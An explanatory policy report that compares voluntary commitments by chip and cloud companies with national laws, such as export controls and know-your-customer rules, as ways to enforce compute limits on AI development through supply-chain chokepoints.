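# Company Commitments versus State Agreements in AI Regimes Built on Chip and Cloud Chokepoints

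## How AI could be limited through its suppliers

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. The largest systems run on tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and very few firms can design these chips, manufacture them or build the machines needed to make them. A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few firms that a refusal to supply blocks most buyers. Since October 2022, the United States has used chokepoints in the chip industry to keep advanced chips away from China. Some researchers and campaigners would also use them to limit the AI that anyone may build. Suppliers would enforce the limit by refusing chips, machines or computing time to those who meant to exceed it. A chokepoint regime is a set of limits enforced in this way. A gatekeeper is a firm that decides who gets chips or compute, whether by choice or because the law requires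 it to.

Arms control usually begins with governments, but a chokepoint regime might not have to. A small number of companies would be responsible for refusing to sell chips or cloud access, and their promises could in principle cover much of the supply. Whether such promises could replace a treaty is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how a chip gets from its designer to its user.

### One chip, from design to rental

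Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs its processors but has other companies make them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a data project from a group that tracks AI computing, lists three more American firms (AMD, Google and Amazon) among the leading designers. Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which uses light to print the circuits onto silicon wafers. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that the machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a buyer that ASML turned away could not expect a second supplier to appear soon.

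The processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this high-bandwidth memory in stacks that sit beside the processor. TSMC then joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI, the processor is fabricated about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packaged about eight weeks before. Memory has become the most expensive part, at roughly two-thirds of component spending by the end of 2025, and the four American designers used nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of that year.

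A supplier can be a chokepoint even when its product is not scarce. The same four designers took only about 11% of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, because makers of phones and personal computers want those wafers too, and an AI firm that ran short could outbid other buyers. But TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, so a designer it refused would have very little chance of placing the order elsewhere, however many wafers were available.

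Packaged chips go into servers, which go into data centres. In its filing for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to "hyperscalers", meaning the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. Firms that rent out AI compute are called compute providers. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google; smaller and newer specialists, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are called neoclouds. An AI developer who rents from a compute provider uses the chips without possessing them, by sending instructions over a network, possibly from another country. This is called remote access.

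Each of these firms could refuse something different. ASML could refuse to sell new machines and stop servicing those it has already delivered. The MATCH Act, a US bill described in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026), would require ASML to do both in China's case. TSMC could refuse to manufacture a particular customer's design. The memory makers could withhold memory, as US rules have already made them do. Epoch AI reports that Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new controls effectively closed that market. Nvidia could refuse a sale or attach conditions to it.

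Refusing to supply chips or the equipment to make them does not stop a chip that is already running. Only the party that holds the chip, usually a compute provider, can cut off a user, in the crudest case by disconnecting the network or the power. Refusal far upstream therefore affects a great many future chips but takes months or years to have an effect, while a compute provider can cut off a single customer immediately.

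The real chain is much longer. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides it into 14 layers and 137 elements. Drawing on their country profiles, Liu and Turobov argue that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough by itself to establish government control. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the positions they recorded, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four.

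### Why limits on AI turn to compute

Many people who want a ceiling do not want to stop AI altogether. One example is *How to not build AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks), a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre would let developers go on building what he calls "Tool AI", but would bar systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until someone can guarantee that they are secure.

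Limits on generality or autonomy are hard to enforce because nobody has an agreed measure of either, and an inspector standing outside a data centre cannot see them. The proposals therefore look for something that an inspector can see. Developers make AI out of data, algorithms and compute. Once data and algorithms are public, there is little hope of controlling them, because anyone can copy them almost for free. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed, as Sastry and colleagues note. A trained model is just as easy to copy, and a single copy runs on relatively little compute. Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating development as well as use largely because, by the time a dangerous model exists, it may be too late to find every machine on which it runs.

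Each chip has to be made in a factory, and while one user's calculation occupies it, nobody else can use that capacity. Chips have published speeds, and an auditor can count them. The large data centres that house them can draw more than 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Few firms make the chips. Sastry and colleagues summarise these properties as excludability, quantifiability, detectability and a concentrated supply chain.

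Aguirre proposes two initial limits, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps. One is a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP on the total computation behind any AI model's output, and the other is a limit of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second on the rate at which a model runs. A cluster working steadily at the second limit would take ten million seconds, a little under four months, to reach the first.

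Compute only roughly tracks the risk these proposals aim to limit. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and adds legal liability and safety licensing to a compute cap because the cap alone would probably not prevent AGI unless it were quite low. A cap also treats narrow and general systems of the same size alike. Because better algorithms produce more capable systems from the same amount of compute, a fixed cap becomes less restrictive every year, and Sastry and colleagues point out that small specialised models with dangerous abilities would fall below it. Evasion with ordinary computers looks like a smaller problem for now. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog essay of July 2026, the largest training run distributed across separate locations had reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even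 that run used AI chips.

### The legal tools that already exist

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on chips. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names companies and institutions that suppliers may not serve without a licence.

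Such controls would be weak if they covered only goods from American factories, since TSMC and ASML are based elsewhere. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends them to goods that foreign firms make with US technology or software, or with equipment derived from US technology. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by December 2024 BIS had extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any US-origin chip, and that a chip counted as US-origin if American machines had helped to make it. CSIS says practically every chip in the world meets that definition. No American ally has a meaningful equivalent to the rule. CSIS still concludes that the US controls cannot succeed without the allies, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control chokepoints that the US does not.

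A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a firm to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the product for, and to refuse or report suspicious cases. Banks have long had such duties. BIS proposed extending them to American cloud providers and their foreign resellers, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. For chips, a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) makes certain licences for sales to China depend on the buyer screening its own users to prevent unauthorised remote access.

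### Who could release a firm from its duty

Companies do the refusing in every version of a chokepoint regime. The versions differ in who could let a company off.

Under firm-level participation, limits on AI rest on companies' own commitments and contracts, with no agreement between states. Nvidia could require buyers in its sales contracts to keep training runs under a ceiling, and compute providers could put the same requirement in their rental terms. Sastry and colleagues count industry self-regulation among the ways of enforcing norms on AI, and it can begin without legislation. But a board can withdraw its company's commitment, and a competitor may never have made one.

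A government can impose the duty by national law instead, as the United States does with export controls. The company must then comply, but the government can still change the rule. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Other countries may also resist a national law that reaches their companies. The MATCH Act would hold a Dutch company to American restrictions under threat of sanctions, and Reiners reports that Dutch diplomats and the royal family have lobbied against it.

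State-level participation means that governments bind themselves to limits, by treaty or a similar agreement, and enforce them at home. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such arrangement, a "Compute Pause Button" with production quotas, export controls, a global register of chips and know-your-customer (KYC) checks on buyers. Astral Codex Ten describes another, "Plan A", in which the United States and China would both require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and submit to inspection. Eventually the chips would carry software that let either country halt them. To release its own firms from such a deal, a government would have to break its agreement with another government that was monitoring its compliance.

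Aguirre's proposal also belongs with the agreements between states. Keep the Future Human holds that verifying a compute limit would need the cooperation of only "a handful of large companies", but the limit would already be law by then. Aguirre expects governments to enforce it on companies, and agreements between states to bind the governments.

### Denying a rival and limiting everyone

Nearly all the practical experience with chip chokepoints comes from American efforts to hold back China. A regime that limited what anyone may build would rely on the same firms and much of the same law, but the firms would have to do different things.

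Because AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell chips withheld from Chinese buyers to other customers. In the quarter to April 2026 it shipped no Hopper data-centre chips to China, down from $4.6 billion worth a year earlier, which was then about a tenth of its revenue. Its total revenue still rose 85%. It then reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026 and forecast $130 billion for the next, assuming no sales of data-centre compute to China. ASML is more exposed because around a fifth of its revenue comes from China, but it is still allowed to sell to most of its customers.

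A universal limit would also apply to Nvidia's other buyers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's stock-market filing, puts hyperscale sales at $60.1 billion in the October quarter, just over half of Nvidia's total. In the April quarter, three direct customers accounted for 54% of revenue, though some may be server makers or distributors who pass the chips on. Nvidia also estimated that a single AI company contributed a "meaningful amount" of that revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. These are the buyers that a ceiling on frontier AI would bind. Nvidia would not lose all their business, because they could still buy chips to run permitted systems. How much demand would survive depends on where the ceiling is set, and the China controls offer no evidence on that.

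Some suppliers would also have to restrain themselves. Google designs AI chips, rents out compute and trains its own frontier models, so a limit on everyone would require it to deny compute to its own model developers. Nvidia put $18.6 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in the April quarter, including some firms that make AI models. It has since announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, a platform through which developers share models. Denying chips to China creates no such conflict within a supplier.

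A universal ceiling also changes what a supplier has to monitor. To keep computing power from a rival, a supplier mainly has to know where chips go and who rents them, and the typical failure is diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country not entitled to them. Under a universal ceiling, the offender may be a lawful owner of 100,000 chips who runs too large a computation on them. Lessons from the China controls about smuggling and false customers apply fairly well to such a regime. They are much less useful for judging whether a supplier could detect a forbidden use by a customer it knows, or would act against its largest customer if it did.

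Governments also have more reason to deny a rival chips and cloud services than to accept a general limit, which would bind their own leading companies. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that when the AI industry proposed slowing frontier development in September 2026, Trump rejected the idea, saying America must stay ahead of China. The executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

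Some people want to deny China AI chips as a step towards restraint. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, attributes to the AI developer Anthropic and many advocates of tighter controls the view that if the next stage of AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States could accept them only if China slowed down in parallel. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would give the United States 12 times the compute available to Chinese firms in 2027, instead of six times. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposes tighter controls, arguing that they push China towards self-reliance. Rhodium projects that under strict enforcement the American lead in 2030 would be 17-fold if Chinese chipmaking expands slowly, but only fivefold if it expands well. The additional Chinese chips would go from Chinese factories to Chinese data centres without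 passing through Nvidia, TSMC or an American compute provider, so no promise by those firms would cover them. ASML would keep some influence because it still services the machines it has sold in China.

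## The case for relying on a few firms

If the few companies that make AI chips or rent them out all refused to serve anyone who exceeded a limit on AI, the limit would bind most developers before any government had agreed to it. Advocates of relying on such commitments expect them to take effect sooner than a treaty and reach further than one country's law.

### How concentrated the market is

The available market shares measure slightly different things. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives a 2023 figure for advanced chips. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives a newer figure, from the research firm TrendForce, for all contract chipmaking, including older kinds of chip that have little to do with AI. *Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025) gives Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). This excludes the AI chips that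 Google and Amazon design for themselves, which are not GPUs, so Nvidia's share of all AI chips is smaller. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports business spending on all cloud infrastructure, from storage to AI training.

| Stage | Leading firms | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | 2024 | Sastry and colleagues |
| Advanced chip fabrication | TSMC | Over 90% | 2023 | CSIS |
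| All contract chipmaking | TSMC | 72.5% | April–June 2026 | Focus Taiwan |
| Data-centre GPUs | Nvidia | 92% | Published 2025 | Weymouth |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | 67% | April–June 2026 | CRN |

TSMC has no close competitor. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports that Samsung is second in the same TrendForce ranking with 5.9% and SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, is third with 5.4%. The three big clouds have also been gaining share. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put them at 61% of spending in the third quarter of 2023 and 63% two years later. Neoclouds are growing faster, but from a very low base. According to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, CoreWeave's quarterly revenue went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion within two years,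 but that is little more than 1% of the market. CoreWeave's share of AI computing alone must be larger, since it sells little else.

### Boards instead of parliaments

The main suppliers are the firms in the table, the three memory makers and AMD, so a commitment from all of them would need the agreement of ten boards of directors. An American treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate and the consent of every other country joining. President Trump's rejection of the industry's proposed slowdown suggests that governments may not want a limit at all.

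A limit could start with fewer than ten firms. Since a chip has to pass through every stage of the supply chain, a condition imposed at one stage can apply to everything that comes out of it. If Nvidia alone refused to sell to anyone who broke the limit, and made its buyers pass the rule on to their own customers, the rule would apply to every new Nvidia chip, even if Amazon, Microsoft and Google promised nothing. A promise from TSMC could bring in most of the chips that Nvidia does not design. TSMC sells to designers and may not know who will eventually use a chip, but it could refuse to manufacture for any designer that had not adopted similar terms.

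Contracts also cross borders more easily than laws do. A Malaysian data centre that orders Nvidia servers accepts the seller's terms when it signs, and no parliament has to ratify them. Nvidia can also restrict buyers who order from other companies. *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro, which build the chips into servers, then told customers that Nvidia would not allow the orders to ship. Nvidia was responding to new American licence requirements rather than acting voluntarily, but it could use the same partners to enforce a rule of its own.

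Weymouth, a political economist at Georgetown University, argues that technology companies already make rules of this sort for the whole world. Most AI developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming interface, which became the industry standard without any public body adopting it. OpenAI decides through its licence terms who may use its most advanced systems. Weymouth calls such companies "digital warlords" and considers their power a threat to states. Supporters of company commitments can accept that description without seeing a threat, because their plan needs companies that can set terms worldwide.

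### Nvidia's 51% condition

The closest thing so far to a worldwide contractual limit is a condition that Nvidia reportedly set for its cloud customers in 2026. The *Financial Times* broke the story on 3 November. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) states that Nvidia told cloud providers they must sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Five people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the condition applied only to new contracts. Nvidia had never imposed such a restriction before, and its sales staff and regional teams passed it on by word of mouth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* describes the policy as global and notes that operators with Chinese customers would now have to track those customers' share of their business.

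Stan reports the threshold in terms of who the customer is. Some accounts instead describe it as a minimum share of revenue from outside China, which would be a different rule. A Chinese company that rents chips in Singapore through a Singapore office is a customer outside China but still a Chinese company. When a rule is unwritten, a cloud provider has no text to consult on awkward cases, such as a joint venture with a large Chinese shareholder.

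The condition is also looser than it may sound, because it limits the Chinese share of a provider's sales but not the amount. A provider with $100 million of non-Chinese business could sell about $96 million of services to Chinese companies, and more as the rest of its business grew. The condition would probably never constrain a large cloud provider with customers all over the world. It would mostly affect smaller providers, particularly in Asia, that built data centres with Chinese tenants in mind.

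Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, but said in a statement that America could not win the AI race unless American AI infrastructure won worldwide. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, said she did not know of the report and asked for fair and non-discriminatory treatment of companies from every country.

*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes foreign cloud providers scrambling to respond and quotes one unhappy reaction: "It will definitely hurt business." The evidence is better on how providers reacted to the American government's rules, which followed about two weeks later and required licences for advanced chips going to the four South-east Asian countries. Ronit Jain, whose start-up is building an exchange for computing capacity, told The Business Times (*Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China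 demand*, 2026) that neoclouds with Chinese tenants now had spare capacity and were trying to sell it to American buyers. On Jain's index, the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. It had already been falling during October, before either rule was known, and was still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier. Providers who lost Chinese business therefore had a fairly good market in which to replace it, and they might have resisted harder in a slump.

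If the *Financial Times* report is right, Nvidia required companies in many countries to accept a limit on their customers and start counting them, and it did not have to negotiate with any of their governments. It is unknown whether the providers will comply. The condition covers only new contracts and was a month old at the start of December.

### Leverage after the sale

A cloud provider could ignore Nvidia's condition once it has paid for its chips, so its main reason to obey is that it will want more. AI chips are scarce and each generation is much faster than the last, so a provider that stops receiving new ones will have an ageing fleet within a few years while its competitors have a new one. Nvidia decides who gets the next delivery, and it also backs the financing of data centres, so some customers depend on it for capital as well as hardware.

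Nvidia used this power earlier in 2026. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*, again drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that the company drew up a list of approved buyers after closer checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. More than half of its previous customers in the region failed the checks, particularly neoclouds, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*. Those it dropped could reapply after making changes. This chance to return probably changes behaviour more than a permanent ban would, because a company that cannot get back on the list has no reason to reform.

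Nvidia can withhold service from its customers, as ASML can. It can refuse to replace failed parts, send software updates or help when a cluster of thousands of chips stops working properly. Jensen Huang has argued that data centres built with smuggled chips are a dead end because nobody will service, update or support them. If software could report a chip's location, Nvidia would know which chips to stop supporting.

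Huang's argument is only partly convincing. The Next Web also reports that servers with B300 chips were selling in China for around $1 million, close to double the American list price. Buyers would not pay that much for equipment they expected to be useless. A chip keeps running on the software it already has, and a capable engineering team can provide some support itself. Losing the supplier's support makes a forbidden cluster more expensive and less reliable. The threat of losing future supply is a stronger deterrent, but only for customers who plan to keep buying from the supplier.

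### What a commitment would have to contain

The 51% condition would be a poor model for a general limit on AI, because nobody outside Nvidia and its customers can read it. A workable commitment would have to be public and specific enough for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept it. It would also have to address what customers of any nationality do with the chips.

A current Nvidia chip can plausibly sustain 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that rate, one chip would take about 278 million hours to reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and 100,000 chips would take just under four months. Renting them at the late November price would cost about $2 billion. A compute provider already keeps records that would reveal a rental this large, because it has to bill the customer.

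A commitment could therefore express the ceiling in chip-hours. Compute providers would refuse any job that would exceed it. Nvidia and the other chip designers would refuse to sell to any compute provider that had not adopted the rule, or to any buyer whose ultimate owner they could not identify. The ownership test could copy guidance that BIS issued in May 2026, which is based on where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, regardless of where the buyer is located.

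The designers would need to record the number of chips in each large shipment, the building they went to, and their owner. Providers would record the customer behind each large rental and the chip-hours it used. A customer could still spread one training run over several providers, each of which would see only its own part. To catch this, providers would have to report large customers to a common body well before they reached the ceiling, perhaps at a tenth of it, and that body would add up each customer's use. Lawyers would have to design the arrangement carefully, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree about their customers.

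Auditors would check the records against the buildings. They can count chips and compare invoices with electricity use. Nvidia has some experience with simpler checks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* reports that, for its list of approved buyers, the company sent out field inspectors and telephoned customers to find out whether their businesses were genuine. Companies that train models on their own chips produce no rental invoices, so they would have to keep logs of large jobs and let an auditor read them. Because these companies include Google and Amazon, this clause is one of the most important and probably the hardest to get signed. The auditor would also need to be independent of the supplier, which earns more if the customer passes.

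If a customer broke the terms, the supplier would first suspend deliveries, then end support, and would restore both once the customer had fixed the problem. The supplier would have to tell the other signatories, or the customer would order from one of them instead. CSIS suggests rewarding buyers who volunteer to verify their end users by offering them American technology on easier terms. Its proposal concerns export controls, but a supplier could apply the same idea when deciding who gets scarce chips first.

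A signatory might break its commitment. The agreement could require a year's notice before any company withdrew, which would at least give governments time to react. It could also oblige suppliers further up the chain to act. For example, TSMC could refuse new orders from a chip designer that had abandoned its promise, although that would mean turning away a very large customer when no law required it to.

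### A precedent from gene synthesis

Gene-synthesis companies have had an agreement like this since 2009. They make DNA to order from sequences that customers send, and someone could use the service to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. Five of the companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen what they sold. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

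The consortium's rules, called the Harmonized Screening Protocol, contain most of what a compute commitment would need. Members compare the sequence of each gene order with a database of regulated pathogens. They check the customer's identity and institution, and whether either appears on a sanctions list. They refuse orders they cannot clear, report suspicious ones to the authorities and keep their records for at least eight years.

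The protocol binds only the companies that join it. A customer whom the members turn away can look for a supplier that does not screen, and that supplier avoids paying experts to review doubtful orders. The members cannot cut off its supplies, because the equipment and chemicals for making DNA are widely available. In 2024 the White House tried to reach such suppliers by issuing a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. A May 2025 executive order called for revising or replacing that framework.

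Joining the consortium does not guarantee good screening either. MIT researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six suppliers, including consortium members, sent the fragments.

Chip companies would have two advantages over the consortium. A chip designer that stayed out of an agreement would still need a manufacturer, and a manufacturer would still need ASML's machines, so members could pressure non-members in a way that DNA companies cannot. Small failures would also matter less. One wrongly filled DNA order might be enough to cause a disaster. A developer trying to break Aguirre's ceiling in a few months would need something like 100,000 chips, so a few thousand from an uncommitted supplier would not be enough.

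Gene-synthesis companies, however, rarely have to refuse anyone, and the customers they do refuse are worth very little to them, whereas a ceiling on frontier AI would restrict the chip companies' largest buyers. The consortium's survival since 2009 is therefore weak evidence that chip companies would keep an expensive promise.

### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on committed firms continuing to supply most of the compute that matters. Strict terms could reduce their share. CSIS warns that buyers may turn to suppliers they regard as more neutral if American chips come with too many controls, and The Next Web expects Chinese chipmakers to pick up some of the Asian business that Nvidia has dropped.

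The case also depends on boards keeping to a limit when their largest customers want to exceed it, and on suppliers being able to find out when a customer has done so. Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possible chip diversion, suggest that Nvidia has had trouble even with the narrower task of keeping chips from China.

Finally, the companies would have to want to make and keep such promises, and governments would have to let them. There is little evidence on either point, because Washington influenced nearly everything described here. Nvidia tightened its list of buyers under American pressure and stopped the South-east Asian shipments after a new American rule. The 51% condition is the closest to an independent decision, but Nvidia introduced it while American officials were trying to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad.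 Weymouth expects states to respond to private control over AI by bringing the companies into government-led alliances. If so, a company may be able to set terms for the whole world only as long as its government finds those terms useful.

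## The case for making firms gatekeepers by law

A government can turn suppliers into gatekeepers without signing a treaty. National law would specify which customers chip designers, factories and compute providers must check and which they must refuse, and a regulator would punish companies that didn't comply. The United States already regulates chip sales this way, and since 19 November 2026 it has regulated some renting of chips as well. Supporters of this approach agree that a few firms control the supply, but they doubt those firms would keep turning away business unless the law required it.

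### What a law adds to a promise

The most developed plan of this kind is Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Egan and Heim wrote it soon after seven leading American AI companies agreed to voluntary safety standards. They objected that the standards were unenforceable and that companies outside the group were unlikely to follow them.

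A supplier that keeps a promise to turn away a customer loses the sale, and the customer can rent from a competitor that promised nothing. If the law imposes the same duty on every supplier in the country, domestic competitors have to refuse that customer too. This may be one reason Microsoft was already calling for know-your-customer (KYC) rules in 2023, since a company that expects to check its customers anyway is better off if its rivals bear the same cost.

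Competition law is another reason to involve the government. Providers would have to share information to catch a customer that splits a large project among them, and Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict this. They recommend official guidance on what providers may share, and say that Congress could protect the exchange by statute. American regulators have already said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

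A company's promises also depend on who runs it. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), less than two weeks after the first report of Nvidia's 51% condition. The new management could drop that condition as informally as the company introduced it. A regulation remains law until officials publish a change, although they may stop enforcing it sooner.

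A regulator can also punish violations. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison. Exporters must keep records for five years and produce them when officials ask, whereas an outsider has no right to see how Nvidia applies its own conditions. Egan and Heim emphasize penalties because American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until regulators fined one of them.

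### How a KYC scheme for compute would work

Egan and Heim would first set a threshold, so that providers investigate only the customers who could be building the most capable models. They measure it in total operations and suggest starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. It might have to fall as algorithms improved, or it could rise if society became better at handling the risks.

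A customer approaching the threshold would have to prove its identity. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and senior managers, and the identity of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would check these against government registries and ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it.

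The provider would then track use in chip-hours. Suppose the threshold were 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly the outside estimates for GPT-4, and the provider counted each chip at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The customer would reach the threshold after about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 23 days on 10,000 chips. Egan and Heim propose warnings at 50% and 80%, which would come after about 12 and 18 days. If the customer had not passed its checks by day 23, the provider would cut it off.

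Most cases would probably be less dramatic. Orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars, and customers usually negotiate them with a sales team in advance, so the provider would know from the start that it had to make the checks. Egan and Heim also expect few borderline customers, because most users need either far less compute than a frontier developer or well over the threshold. The count would still be rough, because developers run experiments before the final training run, and total use can be two to four times what that run consumes.

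Providers would have to report some customers to the government. Egan and Heim list possible warning signs, including unexplained funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for much more compute than today's leading models need. A new unit in the Commerce Department would receive the reports and could order a provider to pause or end its service to a customer. The unit could also make spot checks, fine providers that deliberately broke the rules, and reward employees who reported such violations.

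Egan and Heim would bar companies on the Entity List from using compute above the threshold without a licence, but they oppose a blanket ban on Chinese customers. A ban would remove the provider's power to cut off a Chinese customer at any time, and would encourage Chinese companies to build or find other suppliers.

Because the threshold applies to customers of every nationality, the scheme would suit a universal ceiling better than most of the China controls do. It sets no ceiling, but a government could add one and use the same checks to apply it. Egan and Heim suggest that if the voluntary safety commitments became law, a provider would similarly have to confirm that a customer met them before granting access. They also cite a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI start-up Inflection, that the United States should allow only companies that accept minimum standards to buy its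 best chips.

The scheme mainly covers rented computing, but a universal ceiling would most need it to cover training that companies such as Google or Amazon can do on their own chips. Egan and Heim say it could be desirable to make such companies monitor their own use and keep the same records, but they leave the details to further research. They expect the president would have to grant Commerce additional authority to cover in-house computing.

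### Four jobs for a compute provider

Compute providers can do more than a KYC scheme requires. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that providers should have legal obligations in four roles. As a securer, the provider protects AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, for instance against model theft. As a record keeper, it lets policymakers see who is using large amounts of compute. As a verifier, it checks what customers are doing, and as an enforcer it acts against those who break the rules.

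Heim and colleagues say that providers acting as verifiers can learn a good deal without reading a customer's code or data. Information they mostly already have can show what type of work a customer is running, such as large-scale training or inference (running a finished model), and how much compute it has used. For example, Tim Fist, one of Heim's co-authors, says in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024) that customers with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips on a fast network are "probably not hosting a fashion blog."

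The roles can conflict. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which technically prevents them from seeing the customer's data. This helps protect a valuable model from theft, but it also leaves the provider with less information when the government asks what the model is for. A law would have to specify how much a provider must know, and American law has so far been clearer about identifying customers than about knowing what they are doing.

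### How renting escaped export controls

For years BIS did not regard renting out remote access to a computer as an export. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and again in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. An export meant sending hardware, software or technology abroad, and a customer who sent instructions to a remote computer and got results back had received none of these.

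This mattered little until BIS began to restrict AI chips in October 2022. A Chinese company could no longer buy the best chips for a data centre in China, but it could still use them in someone else's. In November 2023, BIS began to require a licence for sales to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, wherever the buyer was located, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. These companies could still rent the chips. *Remote Access Security Act*, by the data-centre company Introl, describes how the Chinese firm INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia.

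The Commerce Department proposed a cloud rule in January 2024, 480 days after the first chip controls. It drew on Donald Trump's 2021 executive order about foreign hackers using American clouds and Joe Biden's 2023 executive order about AI. American cloud providers would have had to identify their foreign customers and anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer. A provider that could not verify a customer would not have been allowed to open the account. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, notes that the required information included the internet addresses from which a customer managed its account.

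Commerce has no direct authority over a foreign company that resells Amazon's or Microsoft's services, so it proposed to make the American provider responsible. The provider would have had to ensure that each reseller ran its own identification programme, certify this every year, and drop any reseller that failed to correct a problem within 30 days. When a foreign customer trained a large model with potentially dangerous cyber abilities, the provider would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have covered the compute used, the expected dates and how the developer was protecting the model.

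Commerce could also have ordered providers to cut off a foreign customer or, in extreme cases, a whole country, including its many legitimate users. According to Welch, providers would have had 180 days to comply, and an order would have lapsed after a year unless Commerce extended it. Fist thought the rule was a solid way to close some gaps but saw practical problems. It defined a reportable model as having "at least tens of billions of parameters" but gave no amount of compute. Fist also noted that a customer rich enough to train a frontier model could afford shell companies and false documents.

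Gilbert + Tobin expected the rule to take effect later in 2024. Commerce had not finished it by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the training reports. Trump's 2021 order remained in force, but the rule does not appear to have become binding.

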